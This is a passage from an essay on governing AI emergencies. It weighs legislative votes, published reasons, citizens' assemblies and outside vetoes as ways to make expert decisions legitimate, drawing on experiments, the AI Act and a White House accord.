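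The evidence for **legislative votes** is weaker than one might expect. In the seven-country experiment of 2017, people in most countries showed no clear preference between experts and parliament for the final decision, and an overwhelming vote in parliament did not keep Monti popular. A vote does give voters somebody to hold responsible. If they can punish a party for backing the experts, they have less reason to turn against the experts or the institution. For this to work, members would have to be able to reject the measure.

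**Published reasons** have the best experimental evidence, although it comes from the trial about the European Central Bank's inflation target and concerns credibility rather than legitimacy. For AI, published reasons could also help with invisible success. If an agency published its forecast before it acted, along with what it expected to happen if it didn't act, outsiders could later check whether the danger had been real. The AI Act requires the Commission to give reasons when it requests access to a model, but those reasons go to the company. Some can't safely be made public, because a full account of how a model helps people make a weapon would itself be dangerous.

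**Citizens' assemblies**, groups of ordinary people chosen by lot who hear evidence and make recommendations, could advise on questions of value, such as how many jobs it is worth losing to make a disaster less likely. The evidence for them is indirect and consists mainly of the popularity of referendums in the 2017 experiment. Unlike a referendum, an assembly leaves out nearly everyone, and people who never attended may not care what it decided. It also needs time to hear evidence, so it could help set the triggers before an emergency but could hardly choose the measures during one.

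The experiments on nuclear power suggest another safeguard, letting outsiders overrule the people in charge, as the local board could by closing the plant. A court or a parliamentary committee could have a similar veto over an AI emergency body. The White House accord offers much less, because its outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board and can't shut anything down.
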